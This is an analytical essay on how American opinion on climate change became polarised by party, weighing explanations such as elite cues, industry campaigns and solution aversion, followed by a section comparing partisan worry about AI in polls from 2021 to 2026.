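*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) describes two national telephone surveys, with identical questions, that measured how this argument affected public opinion. The researchers interviewed 688 randomly chosen adults between 17 September and 5 October 1997, just before a White House conference opened Clinton's campaign for the treaty, and a new sample of 725 between 20 December and 13 February, after the Kyoto talks had ended.

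News coverage surged between the two surveys. The researchers counted 12 television stories on global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December, and newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519. Most of the autumn stories included someone who said warming was real. Only 8% of the television stories and 15% of the newspaper stories included someone who doubted it.

People noticed the debate, and the share who had given global warming at least a moderate amount of thought rose from 54% to 65%. But overall opinion barely moved. The share who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who wanted the government to do "a great deal" or "quite a bit" about it went from 59% to 57%.

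Among people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, the picture was different:

| Share who agreed, before → after | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| Warming will happen in future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
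| Countries that receive American aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues conclude that the two sides moved in opposite directions and that their shifts cancelled out. That is true of the second and third rows of the table. In the other two, strong Republicans hardly moved or moved slightly towards Clinton's position, and the gap grew because strong Democrats moved further towards it.

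The samples are small for this comparison. With 700 interviews, each survey probably reached about 100 strong partisans on each side. With groups of that size, a gap would have to grow by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of these did. All four gaps grew, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the same people answered all four questions, so the results are not independent. On their own, the surveys are suggestive but not conclusive.

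*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article in Resources about the same surveys, reports that the gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among strong partisans who said they knew little or nothing about the subject. Among those who said they knew more, it grew only from 9 points to 11.

Zaller's model seems to predict the opposite, since attentive partisans should pick up their leaders' positions first. But the better-informed partisans were already somewhat further apart before the debate, and these subgroups must have been tiny. The model fits the long-run evidence better. Dunlap and colleagues found that, between 2001 and 2008, Democrats and Republicans with college degrees were 30 points apart on whether the effects of warming had begun, compared with 15 points for those without degrees. Guber likewise concluded from polls in 1990, 2000 and 2010 that people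 divide by party only as they learn about an issue and where their leaders stand.

### Republicans for and against a limit, 2001–2008

In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not carry out the Kyoto Protocol. The following year Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, wrote a memo advising the party to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, because voters who thought the science was settled would want action. He also recommended the phrase "climate change" as less frightening than "global warming". The memo became notorious, but the think tanks had already been making the same argument for years, and 41% of Republicans had told Gallup in March 2001 that the news exaggerated global warming.

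Some prominent Republicans still wanted a limit on emissions. Senators John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a national cap-and-trade system, in which the government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate rejected their bill 55 to 43 in 2003 and a later version 60 to 38 in 2005. Only a handful of Republicans supported it each time. California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, introduced a cap-and-trade system for the state.

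Guber (2020) describes in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* how even the Bush White House, after years of reticence, praised the IPCC's 2007 assessment as a "landmark" report. Bush's policies changed much less than his administration's tone.

In 2008 John McCain won the Republican presidential nomination with cap-and-trade in his platform, and his Democratic opponent, Barack Obama, promised it too. Jaffe (2018), a lawyer who has worked with environmental groups, points to that year as evidence that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed about what the science implied.

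Dunlap asked at the time whether Republican voters would follow McCain or whether he would remain a "maverick" in his own party. By March 2009, it was fairly clear that they had not followed him. In Gallup's annual poll that month, 32% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun, down from 42% a year earlier. McCain had lost the election by then, and a Republican president might have had more influence over his party than a defeated candidate.

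### The House passes a cap, and its Republican supporters disappear

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a cap-and-trade bill by the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) points out that more than one in six House Democrats opposed the bill and that it needed Republican votes to pass. If the eight Republicans had voted no, it would have failed by 211 to 220.

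The bill died in the Senate in July 2010 without a vote. Negotiators there had to win over Republicans as well as Democrats whose states depended on coal and heavy industry. By then the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement formed in Obama's first months in office, was defeating Republicans it considered too willing to compromise. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) gives the example of Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap-and-trade in the House and lost the primary for a Senate seat he had been almost certain to win. McCain, who faced a primary challenge from a conservative radio host, stopped supporting climate bills.

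According to Skocpol, 19 of the 20 serious Republican challengers for Senate seats in 2010 said climate science was inconclusive or wrong. After the election, Representative Fred Upton of Michigan, who wanted to chair the House energy committee, disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem.

### How voters followed

The longest record of voters' views by party comes from Gallup, which has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures up to 2016 are from Dunlap and colleagues, and those for March 2026 are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The last column gives the gap on a second question, whether human activity is the main cause of warming, for the years Gallup asked it.

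| Year | Democrats: already begun | Republicans: already begun | Gap | Gap on human cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 | – |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 17 |
| 2002 | 57% | 47% | 10 | – |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 | 19 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 | – |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 23 | – |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 | 25 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 | 29 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | 32 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 | – |
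| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 37 |
| 2011 | 63% | 35% | 28 | 36 |
| 2012 | 65% | 40% | 25 | 32 |
| 2013 | 68% | 37% | 31 | 42 |
| 2014 | 74% | 34% | 40 | 41 |
| 2015 | 75% | 34% | 41 | 39 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | 62 |

Up to 2016, Gallup interviewed only a little over 1,000 adults per poll, so a change of less than about 11 points in the gap between the parties from one poll to another could be due to chance. By about 2005 the gap was clearly wider than in 1997, when Republicans were a point ahead of Democrats, according to Dunlap's 2008 article. But the change between 2008 and 2010 is too small to interpret by itself.

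Democrats moved first. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who thought warming had already begun rose by 24 points among Democrats and fell by 6 among Republicans. Over the next two years, it fell by another 13 points among Republicans and by 6 among Democrats.

Republicans moved early on a different question, whether the news exaggerated global warming. The share of Republicans who thought it did rose from 37% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, while the share among Democrats fell from 27% to 17%. So many Republicans began to distrust climate news in the early 2000s, before they changed their minds about whether the climate was warming.

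Democrats and Republicans now differ about as much over government action on climate change as they do in their beliefs about it. In a March 2026 Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party, wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

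Voters therefore divided roughly ten years after Congress did, measured from the jump in the League's scores in 1995 to the clear gap in Gallup's polls by 2005. On abortion, ordinary voters took about twice as long to divide after party activists did. The ten-year estimate is rough because the League scores votes on all environmental issues, while Gallup asked about beliefs on climate alone.

Public support for environmental spending is a closer match. Dunlap reports that from the early 1970s until the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically about 10 points more supportive than Republicans, and that the gap began to widen in the late 1990s. On that measure the delay was shorter, perhaps a few years. Karol found that the influence of party kept growing in national election surveys that asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between protecting jobs and protecting the environment.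 After allowing for age, education and sex, the difference associated with being a Democrat rose from 0.39 points in 1996 to 0.83 in 2016.

### Were the 1990s or the years after 2008 decisive?

Skocpol makes a good case for the later period. A supporter of cap-and-trade could win the Republican nomination for president in 2008, but two years later supporting it could end a Republican's career. She thinks the Tea Party enforced a refusal to compromise that Republican leaders might not have been able to impose alone.

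But most of the division was older. Egan and Mullin plot House members' scores from 2007 to 2021 on climate votes alone, excluding votes on issues such as logging and drinking water. The parties were already strongly divided in 2007. Skocpol herself criticises environmental leaders for expecting Republican help in 2009, when the League of Conservation Voters' own scorecards showed how few moderate Republicans remained.

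Voters had also moved far apart before Obama took office. Besides the two questions in the table, Gallup has repeatedly asked whether the news exaggerates global warming and whether it will seriously threaten the respondent's own way of life. The average gap between the parties on these four questions, ignoring its direction, was 16 points in 2001, 33 in 2008 and 39 in 2016. It grew almost three times as much in the seven years before Obama's election as in the eight years after. By 2026 it had reached 60, having grown more since 2016 than in either earlier period.

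The 1990s look like the decisive decade for the split between the parties. By the end of it, the parties in Congress were voting against each other on the environment, energy companies and environmental groups had each sided with a party, and voters were beginning to hear two different accounts of the science. The years from 2009 to 2012 mattered more for legislation. A party that is mostly opposed can still supply the few votes a bill needs, as eight Republicans did for the Waxman-Markey bill. When Democrats passed a major climate law in 2022, no Republican in either chamber voted for it.

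## Which explanations of the climate split hold up?

Any explanation of the climate split has to fit the order of events. Congress divided about ten years before voters did, and Democratic voters changed their minds before Republican ones. A full explanation also has to account for why party leaders took opposite sides and why voters followed them. Researchers know much more about the voters, because they can survey thousands of them and run experiments, but they can't test what would have happened if the Republican Party had been different in the 1990s.

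### Did voters follow their leaders?

Few people can check climate science for themselves, so most rely on someone they trust. According to the elite-cue explanation, voters learned from the news which position on climate change belonged to their side, then adopted it or rejected the other side's. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) warns that voters may follow such cues mechanically, with little regard for their accuracy.

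Guber's three Gallup surveys show how much more politics came to matter on her 18-point scale of environmental worry:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra worry per step from Republican to independent to Democrat | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Extra worry per step from conservative to moderate to liberal | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Predicted difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat | 1.03 | 2.13 | 4.46 |
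| Share of the variation in worry that the model explains | 2% | 5% | 16% |

In the 2010 survey, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it far more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said they understood it well worried less than other Republicans. This pattern is Guber's main evidence that people divide as they learn where their leaders stand.

Self-reported understanding is a weak measure, though. Gallup asked people how well they thought they understood global warming, and 82% answered "fairly well" or "very well". A Republican who is already convinced that the problem is exaggerated may feel well informed for that reason, and may also read more about it, so opinion could be producing the reported understanding rather than the reverse.

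*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) dealt with part of this problem by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their doubts about evolution. If well-informed conservatives were just better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome science, they should also have doubted evolution more. The contrast makes sense if conservatives learned to doubt climate change from politicians and commentators, and learned to doubt evolution somewhere else, presumably at church.

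Nearly tied elections provide the best causal evidence. When a race for governor is that close, either candidate could have won, so states that narrowly elected a Republican should be similar in most other ways to states that narrowly elected a Democrat. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared them using a method called a regression discontinuity design. He found that electing a Republican governor made Republicans in the state 11 to 16 points less likely to believe in global warming, and had no such effect on Democrats. That is a surprisingly large effect for a governor, and very close races are rare, so the true figure may well be smaller. The design also can't show that anything the governor said about the climate caused the effect.

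Republicans may have been reacting against Democrats as well as following their own side. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and each year from 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure party cues and other possible influences in news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republican supporters, were correlated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Because correlation doesn't establish causation, they also ran an experiment that showed party cues to 3,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The results were consistent with the pattern in the polls.

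A backlash against Democrats would explain two puzzles in the timeline. During the Kyoto debate in 1997, the most partisan Republicans may have become more sceptical about future warming, even though Republicans seldom heard sceptics on the news. And in 2008, Republican voters did not follow their own nominee, John McCain, in supporting cap-and-trade.

Meyer's result fits the backlash explanation less well. Meyer found that Republicans who had just got a Republican governor became more sceptical than those who had got a Democratic one. If Democratic cues mattered most, the reverse should have happened. Perhaps governors mainly influence their own supporters, while a national figure such as Al Gore provokes the other side.

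But Gore's influence is easy to overstate. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. By 2010 the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had fallen from 77% to 59% in Pew's polls, mainly because Republicans had become more sceptical. Guber points out, though, that worry about air and water pollution, which the film was not about, also declined over much the same period. She thinks the recession was probably part of the cause.

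This evidence makes it hard to doubt that cues moved voters, though the size of the effect is less certain. It doesn't explain why leaders who made similar promises in 1988 were sending opposite cues ten years later.

### Did industry and think tanks create the opposition?

Companies that sell fossil fuels had the most to lose from a limit on carbon dioxide. According to this explanation, they and their allies paid for doubt about the science, think tanks published it, and Republican politicians and conservative broadcasters repeated it until it became the party's normal position. Dunlap and colleagues call the network a "denial countermovement". In their account, it includes fossil fuel companies, think tanks, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wealthy conservative donors, front groups, bloggers and a small number of scientists who reject the consensus.

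The campaign is well documented, with records of the Global Climate Coalition's spending, the think tanks' reports and the sceptics' appearances before Congress. Its effect on public opinion is much harder to measure.

Polls offer some support for this explanation. A central aim of the campaign was to persuade Americans that scientists disagreed about global warming. In the Gallup series that Dunlap and colleagues analysed, the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed warming was happening rose from 48% in 1997 to 65% in 2008. It then fell to 52% by 2010, while industry groups and the Tea Party were fighting the cap-and-trade bill. But the recession was at its worst in those years, and in late 2009 sceptics publicised leaked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, which they said showed scientists manipulating data. More Democrats as well as more Republicans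 told Gallup in 2009 that the news exaggerated global warming, so something other than partisan persuasion probably contributed.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a misleading message. In one experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, people who read misinformation about climate science estimated scientific agreement at 44.5 on average, compared with 54.5 for people who did not. The average was 51.6 for people who read an explanation of the misleading technique before reading the misinformation.

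Even this effect is statistically uncertain, because a difference this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time if the misinformation had no effect. Average acceptance of human-caused warming fell only slightly, from 3.39 to 3.29 on the experiment's scale. People's support for free markets predicted their estimate of scientific agreement much better than exposure to the misinformation did.

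*From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a 2026 review, describes a related experiment by McCright (2016). The experiment presented action on climate change as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty or a benefit to public health, and set these appeals against a message denying that humans cause warming. The denial message made people less likely to agree with climate science. Neither experiment can show what two decades of such messages did to a whole party, but both make it plausible that the campaign had some effect.

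Conservatives may also have needed less persuading to doubt climate science, because even without misinformation they read its conclusions as much less certain than scientists intended. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* describes a study that asked 556 Americans to interpret phrases from the IPCC's 2007 report. The panel used "very likely" for anything with a probability above 90%, but participants on average took it to mean about 62%, and conservatives about 50%.

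The main difficulty is timing. John Sununu distrusted climate models before any major conservative think tank published a sceptical report, and most of the think tanks spoke up only after Republicans in Congress had changed course. The gap between Republican and Democratic voters grew mostly after the Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001.

A defender of the explanation can answer most of these objections by pointing out that the coalition was only one part of the network, whose members did not need to reach voters directly. They only had to give Republican politicians money and arguments, and the politicians then passed the arguments on to voters as cues. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test. It also assumes that industry persuaded the politicians, when conservative politicians may have welcomed arguments for a position they already preferred. The dates of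 the think tanks' publications can't show whether industry persuaded them, because lobbyists mostly talk to politicians in private.

### Did Republicans reject the problem because they disliked the remedies?

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedies proposed for it. Many conservatives oppose new taxes and regulations, and most plans to cut carbon dioxide rely on one or the other. A conservative who hears that the answer to global warming is a carbon tax may decide that the warming is exaggerated, which would make the tax unnecessary.

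Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies to test whether people deny problems when they dislike the solutions. In the main climate experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then read about a proposed remedy. The remedy was either a carbon tax or other regulation, or a free-market approach such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave much the same answers whichever remedy they read about.

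Liberals can show the same bias. In another of the studies, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. Suppose the climate experiment had 188 and half of them were Republicans. Then 47 Republicans would have read each version, and the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be:

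1.96 × √((0.22 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 47) ≈ 0.19, or 19 points

So the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the true effect could be anything from about 14 points to about 52.

Later, much larger experiments have found smaller effects from climate messages in general. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first tried to replicate the effects of three highly cited messages on 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that they persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 points, and worked about equally well on both parties. Solution aversion instead predicts that a market-friendly remedy should reassure Republicans and do little for Democrats. Campbell and Kay are among the study's listed authors. Still,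 a short message in a survey may be too weak to undo years of hearing about climate change and regulation together.

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested whether people believe what it suits them to believe, which is the broader tendency behind solution aversion. Their experiment on 4,000 American adults did not support their hypotheses. It did not directly test whether people deny a problem to avoid regulation, but the result makes the 33-point effect look less typical.

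Republicans' dislike of regulation cannot, on its own, explain why beliefs about the climate changed so much, because that attitude hardly changed. Republicans disliked regulation under Ronald Reagan too, and the Senate still approved the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals with no votes against. Heninger (2024) points out in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that support for environmental spending rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats during the 1980s, although the Republican Party was already committed to small government.

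Solution aversion can survive this objection if the aversion begins only once people have heard of a remedy. Until Bill Clinton proposed his energy tax in 1993, no president had asked Americans to pay much to limit carbon dioxide. In the 1990s liberals and conservatives were similarly worried about the environment but already differed over taxes and spending to protect it. This is what one would expect if dislike of the remedy came before doubt about the problem. On a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Megan Mullin said that Republicans' aversion to the remedies feeds back into their beliefs about the problem.

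Campbell and Kay told their participants what the remedy was, but outside the laboratory, voters mostly learn about remedies from politicians and commentators. A Republican was likely to hear about a carbon tax from a Democrat proposing it or a Republican attacking it, so it is hard to tell whether the tax or the politician put people off.

### Did environmentalists choose the wrong allies?

Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the split was avoidable. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the introduction to a series drawn from his 2024 report, argues that climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. In this account, Democrats then proposed several badly designed policies, and fossil fuel companies took the opportunity to ally with Republicans.

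Some of the record supports him. Environmental groups' endorsements and donations went overwhelmingly to Democrats by the early 1990s, and the energy tax of 1993 made climate policy look bad. Republicans were also more open to persuasion than they later became. According to Heninger, the partisan gap on environmental spending in the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, had closed by the end of the 1980s.

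When a reader suggested that the split was specific to climate, Heninger replied that other environmental issues had also become partisan since 1990. This is evidence against the idea that climate change was simply too expensive a problem to stay bipartisan. Guber's surveys support Heninger's claim. By 2010 Republicans worried less than Democrats about air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests, even though protecting rainforests threatened few American companies. Many Republicans seem to have come to see environmentalists in general as belonging to the other side, which an alliance between the movement and the Democrats would help to explain.

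The claim that environmentalists neglected Republicans is the weak point. Chafee, Schneider and other northeastern Republicans worked on climate policy, and the party's presidential candidates apparently turned down the Sierra Club's invitation to debate in the 1988 campaign. Environmentalists could have courted Republicans from other regions, but supporting the claim would require showing which of them were willing to work with environmentalists in, say, 1991, and what they would have wanted in return.

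Heninger argues, partly by elimination, that particular people's choices caused the split, because broad structural or ideological causes would have produced the same split in other countries and at other times. This leaves out structural causes peculiar to the United States, where fossil fuel companies and environmental groups were both powerful and had only two parties to choose between. Once Congress began to consider limits that would seriously reduce the companies' profits, each side had good reason to look for a party to protect its interests, and better diplomacy by the Sierra Club might not have prevented that.

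A bipartisan movement might also have achieved less. Without Gore and Clinton, it's quite possible that neither party would have tried to limit carbon dioxide in the 1990s. The parties would then have stayed closer together, mainly because they had no such limits to argue about.

The alliance was real, and it probably contributed to Republicans seeing climate change as a Democratic cause. But nobody has shown that other allies were available or that choosing them would have prevented the partisan split.

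### Were the parties sorting on everything anyway?

Climate change became a political issue while the parties were polarizing in general, and Egan and Mullin write that the two trends mirror each other in many ways. As conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans disappeared from Congress, more issues lined up along a single scale from liberal to conservative. A new issue was then likely to fall on that scale too, and voters who already thought of themselves as thoroughly liberal or conservative knew where to look for their side's position.

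Personal dislike may have reinforced the process. Dunlap and colleagues cite the political scientist Lilliana Mason, who argues that people whose party and ideology match become angrier at their opponents even if their views are not extreme. They also cite Alan Abramowitz and Steven Webster on "negative partisanship", in which voters care most about keeping the other party out of power. Such hostility would make a backlash against Democratic messages on climate more likely.

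Guber's figures are consistent with this explanation. In 1990, a step from conservative to liberal made less than half as much difference to worry as a step from Republican to Democrat. In 2010, it made more difference than a step in party did. This pattern fits better with the environment becoming part of what it means to be a liberal or a conservative, since party loyalty alone would not produce it.

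But general sorting can't account for the whole gap. The average gap on Pew's ten questions about political values grew by 21 points between 1994 and 2017, or a little under one point a year. The gap on whether the effects of global warming have begun grew from 4 points in 1997 to 34 in 2016. At the average pace, 19 years of general sorting would have added:

(21 ÷ 23) × 19 ≈ 17 points

That is a little over half of the 30-point rise. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked about values and Gallup asked about a matter of fact, and neither gap grew steadily.

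The environment and climate change also divide the parties more than the other issues covered in two surveys. In Gallup's 2010 survey, Democrats and Republicans differed more in their worry about the environment than about almost a dozen social, economic and foreign policy problems. Only illegal immigration came close, and the gap on global warming was even larger than the gap on the environment. Heninger cites a 2023 Pew survey in which people judged whether each of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The partisan gap was 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on any other policy.

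General sorting also doesn't explain why Republicans ended up on the sceptical side. In 1989 it might have seemed natural for the party of George H. W. Bush, Chafee and a successful ozone treaty to claim the issue, with permit trading and nuclear power as its remedies. Something else had to link climate concern to one side of politics before general sorting could widen the gap.

### What other countries rule out

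The gap between left and right on climate change varies widely between countries, which suggests that the issue doesn't naturally divide them. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. Heninger reports that seven showed no statistically significant gap between left and right: Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The United States had the widest gap, almost twice that of any other country.

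Heninger takes the survey as evidence that environmental concern is more likely to lean left than right. Ideology, including a dislike of regulation, may well explain this tendency. But few conservatives in other countries differ from their left-wing neighbours as much as American conservatives do. Psychology that people share across countries can't explain why the American gap is so wide unless something in American politics triggers it.

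General hostility between parties doesn't explain the size of the gap either. Heninger compared the left-right gap on climate in 14 countries with the share of people who saw strong conflicts between supporters of different parties, and found no correlation. South Korea and France, for example, have about as much party conflict as the United States but almost no gap on climate.

France is an especially useful case because its leaders have not sent opposing cues about whether climate change is real. Emmanuel Macron and the far-right leader Marine Le Pen disagree about renewables, but both want mostly nuclear electricity. According to Heninger, no major French party dismisses climate change and all are committed to international climate agreements. French voters seem to have had plenty of partisan anger, but party leaders gave them no cue to split over whether climate change is real. Tesler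 also used differences between countries, changes over time and an experiment, and found that opinion on global warming depends heavily on how common ideological cues are.

The comparison has limits. Fourteen countries are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Pew asked about willingness to change one's own life, not about belief in global warming or support for a law. A conservative who objects to a carbon tax might still be willing to insulate the attic, so the survey could miss solution aversion in countries where it exists. Heninger's figures also compare left with right, whereas Gallup's compare Democrats with Republicans.

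The United States is also unusual in that it produces a great deal of oil, gas and coal, has only two large parties, and relies on private donors for much of its political funding. Any of these could have helped turn a disagreement over energy into a partisan one, and a survey of 17 countries cannot separate their effects.

### Causes and amplifiers

Cues from party leaders are the best-supported explanation for the split among voters. This explanation fits the ten-year delay, the contrast with evolution, the close elections for governor and the case of France. It is also the only one that researchers have tested with several quite different methods.

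The split among leaders probably began with competing interests. Once limits on carbon dioxide became a serious possibility, fossil fuel companies had a reason to fight them, and they found more support among Republicans. Environmental groups already favoured the Democrats. This account is based on dates, donations and documents rather than experiments, so it deserves less confidence. But it explains why the parties could agree on research and voluntary goals before 1993 and then disagree about taxes and binding limits.

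General sorting looks more like an amplifier of the split than its cause. It was under way before climate change became an issue, and without it fewer voters would have followed their party so consistently. It might account for about half of the growth in the gap, but it could have widened a gap on almost any subject. Solution aversion is probably an amplifier too. It made conservatives more receptive to doubts about climate science, but the size of this effect is uncertain because larger experiments have found only small effects from climate messages.

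Some questions remain open because the suspected causes happened together. When a Democrat proposed an energy tax, Republican voters disliked both the tax and the politician, while industry was paying for advertisements against it. Polls from the 1990s are too sparse to separate these influences. Nor can anyone say with much confidence whether environmentalists first moved towards the Democrats or Republicans first turned away from environmentalists, because each shift encouraged the other.

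## How evenly is worry about AI spread across the parties' voters?

In 1990 Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about global warming, and Democrats became much more worried only later. By contrast, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, the two parties were level by mid-2025, and Democrats seem to have moved slightly ahead in 2026. Large majorities of both parties agree that people could lose control of AI, but the parties disagree much more about whom to trust to regulate it.

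### Which party changed its mind

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. In 2021, 37% of all adults were more concerned, so the Republican share must have been in the low 40s that year.

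Up to 2023, both parties grew more worried at about the same pace, and the gap stayed at roughly −12 or −13 points. It closed over the next two years. Worry fell 9 points among Republicans, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the change, and rose 5 points among Democrats.

The most obvious possible reason Republicans have become less worried about AI is that Donald Trump, who returned to the White House in January 2025, has championed the AI industry. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) suggests that his support may be reassuring some people in his party. In the Harris poll it describes, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People often misremember what they used to think, so this is weaker evidence than repeated polling. The two Pew surveys were taken two years apart, so they can't show whether Republicans'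 worry began to fall before or after Trump took office.

Familiarity with AI is a less likely reason. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 25% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats used AI almost every day, which is too small a difference to explain much.

### Democrats move slightly ahead

Other pollsters measured general unease with different questions. In the University of Wisconsin survey *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked how risky AI will be for society. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports views on AI's likely impact on the country over ten years. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a Fox News poll on whether voters viewed AI favourably. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), covers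 whether voters were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | Very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
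| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Negative impact on the country | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| Fox News, in Balara | 17–20 April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Unfavourable opinion of AI | 61% | 47% at most | 14 or more |
| AIPI | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Somewhat or mostly concerned | 61% | 52% | 9 |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. Still, Democrats were more negative in all three of the 2026 polls, and neither of the 2025 polls found a real difference. The gap in Annenberg's poll fell from 12 points to 5 when it repeated its question in June and July. That change is about as large as chance could produce, so the true gap may have been somewhere in between both times. Even the largest of these gaps is small compared with the parties' current 54-point gap on whether the effects of warming have begun.

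Some of the new gap may have little to do with AI. In Annenberg's winter survey, the parties differed most over AI's effect on the economy, which 47% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans expected to be negative. They differed least over its effect on medical research, which 19% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans expected to be negative. Democrats were also more pessimistic about the economy in general. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 10% of Democrats rated economic conditions as good or excellent, compared with 41% of Republicans. Someone who expects the economy to do badly under Trump will probably expect AI's effect on it to be negative too.

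In the Wisconsin survey, worry about AI varied more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those over 65. The parties differed by only 2 points. Since younger voters lean Democratic, age could explain part of any gap between the parties.

### Losing control of AI

None of these questions separates AI risk from worries about deepfakes, homework or the electricity bill.

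The AI Policy Institute, or AIPI, did ask about control. It is an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. In June 2026 it asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements:

- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and Congress should make sure to address it. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed.
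- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed.
- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed.

With party groups of about 350 people each, chance could easily produce all three gaps.

The levels of agreement are probably too high. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and these came without an opposing argument. The first statement also combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is slight, but that Congress might as well look into it, would have to choose between them. When AIPI described a bill requiring safety tests and gave the case for and against, support was 72% in both parties, well below the figures for the statements.

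Inflated agreement matters less for comparing the parties, because everyone was given the same wording, but it could still hide a gap between them. When nearly everyone agrees, a Democrat who is very worried about superintelligence gives the same answer as a Republican who just thinks an off switch is sensible. The 1990 surveys of environmental worry had the same weakness. A voter could also agree with all three statements without expecting AI to kill anyone.

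There is less evidence on worry about AI risk itself than on general unease about AI, and it shows almost no partisan gap. That evidence would be much more convincing if a pollster with no stake in the answer had asked people how likely they thought a disaster caused by AI was, and had repeated the question over several years.

### Trust in the regulator follows the White House

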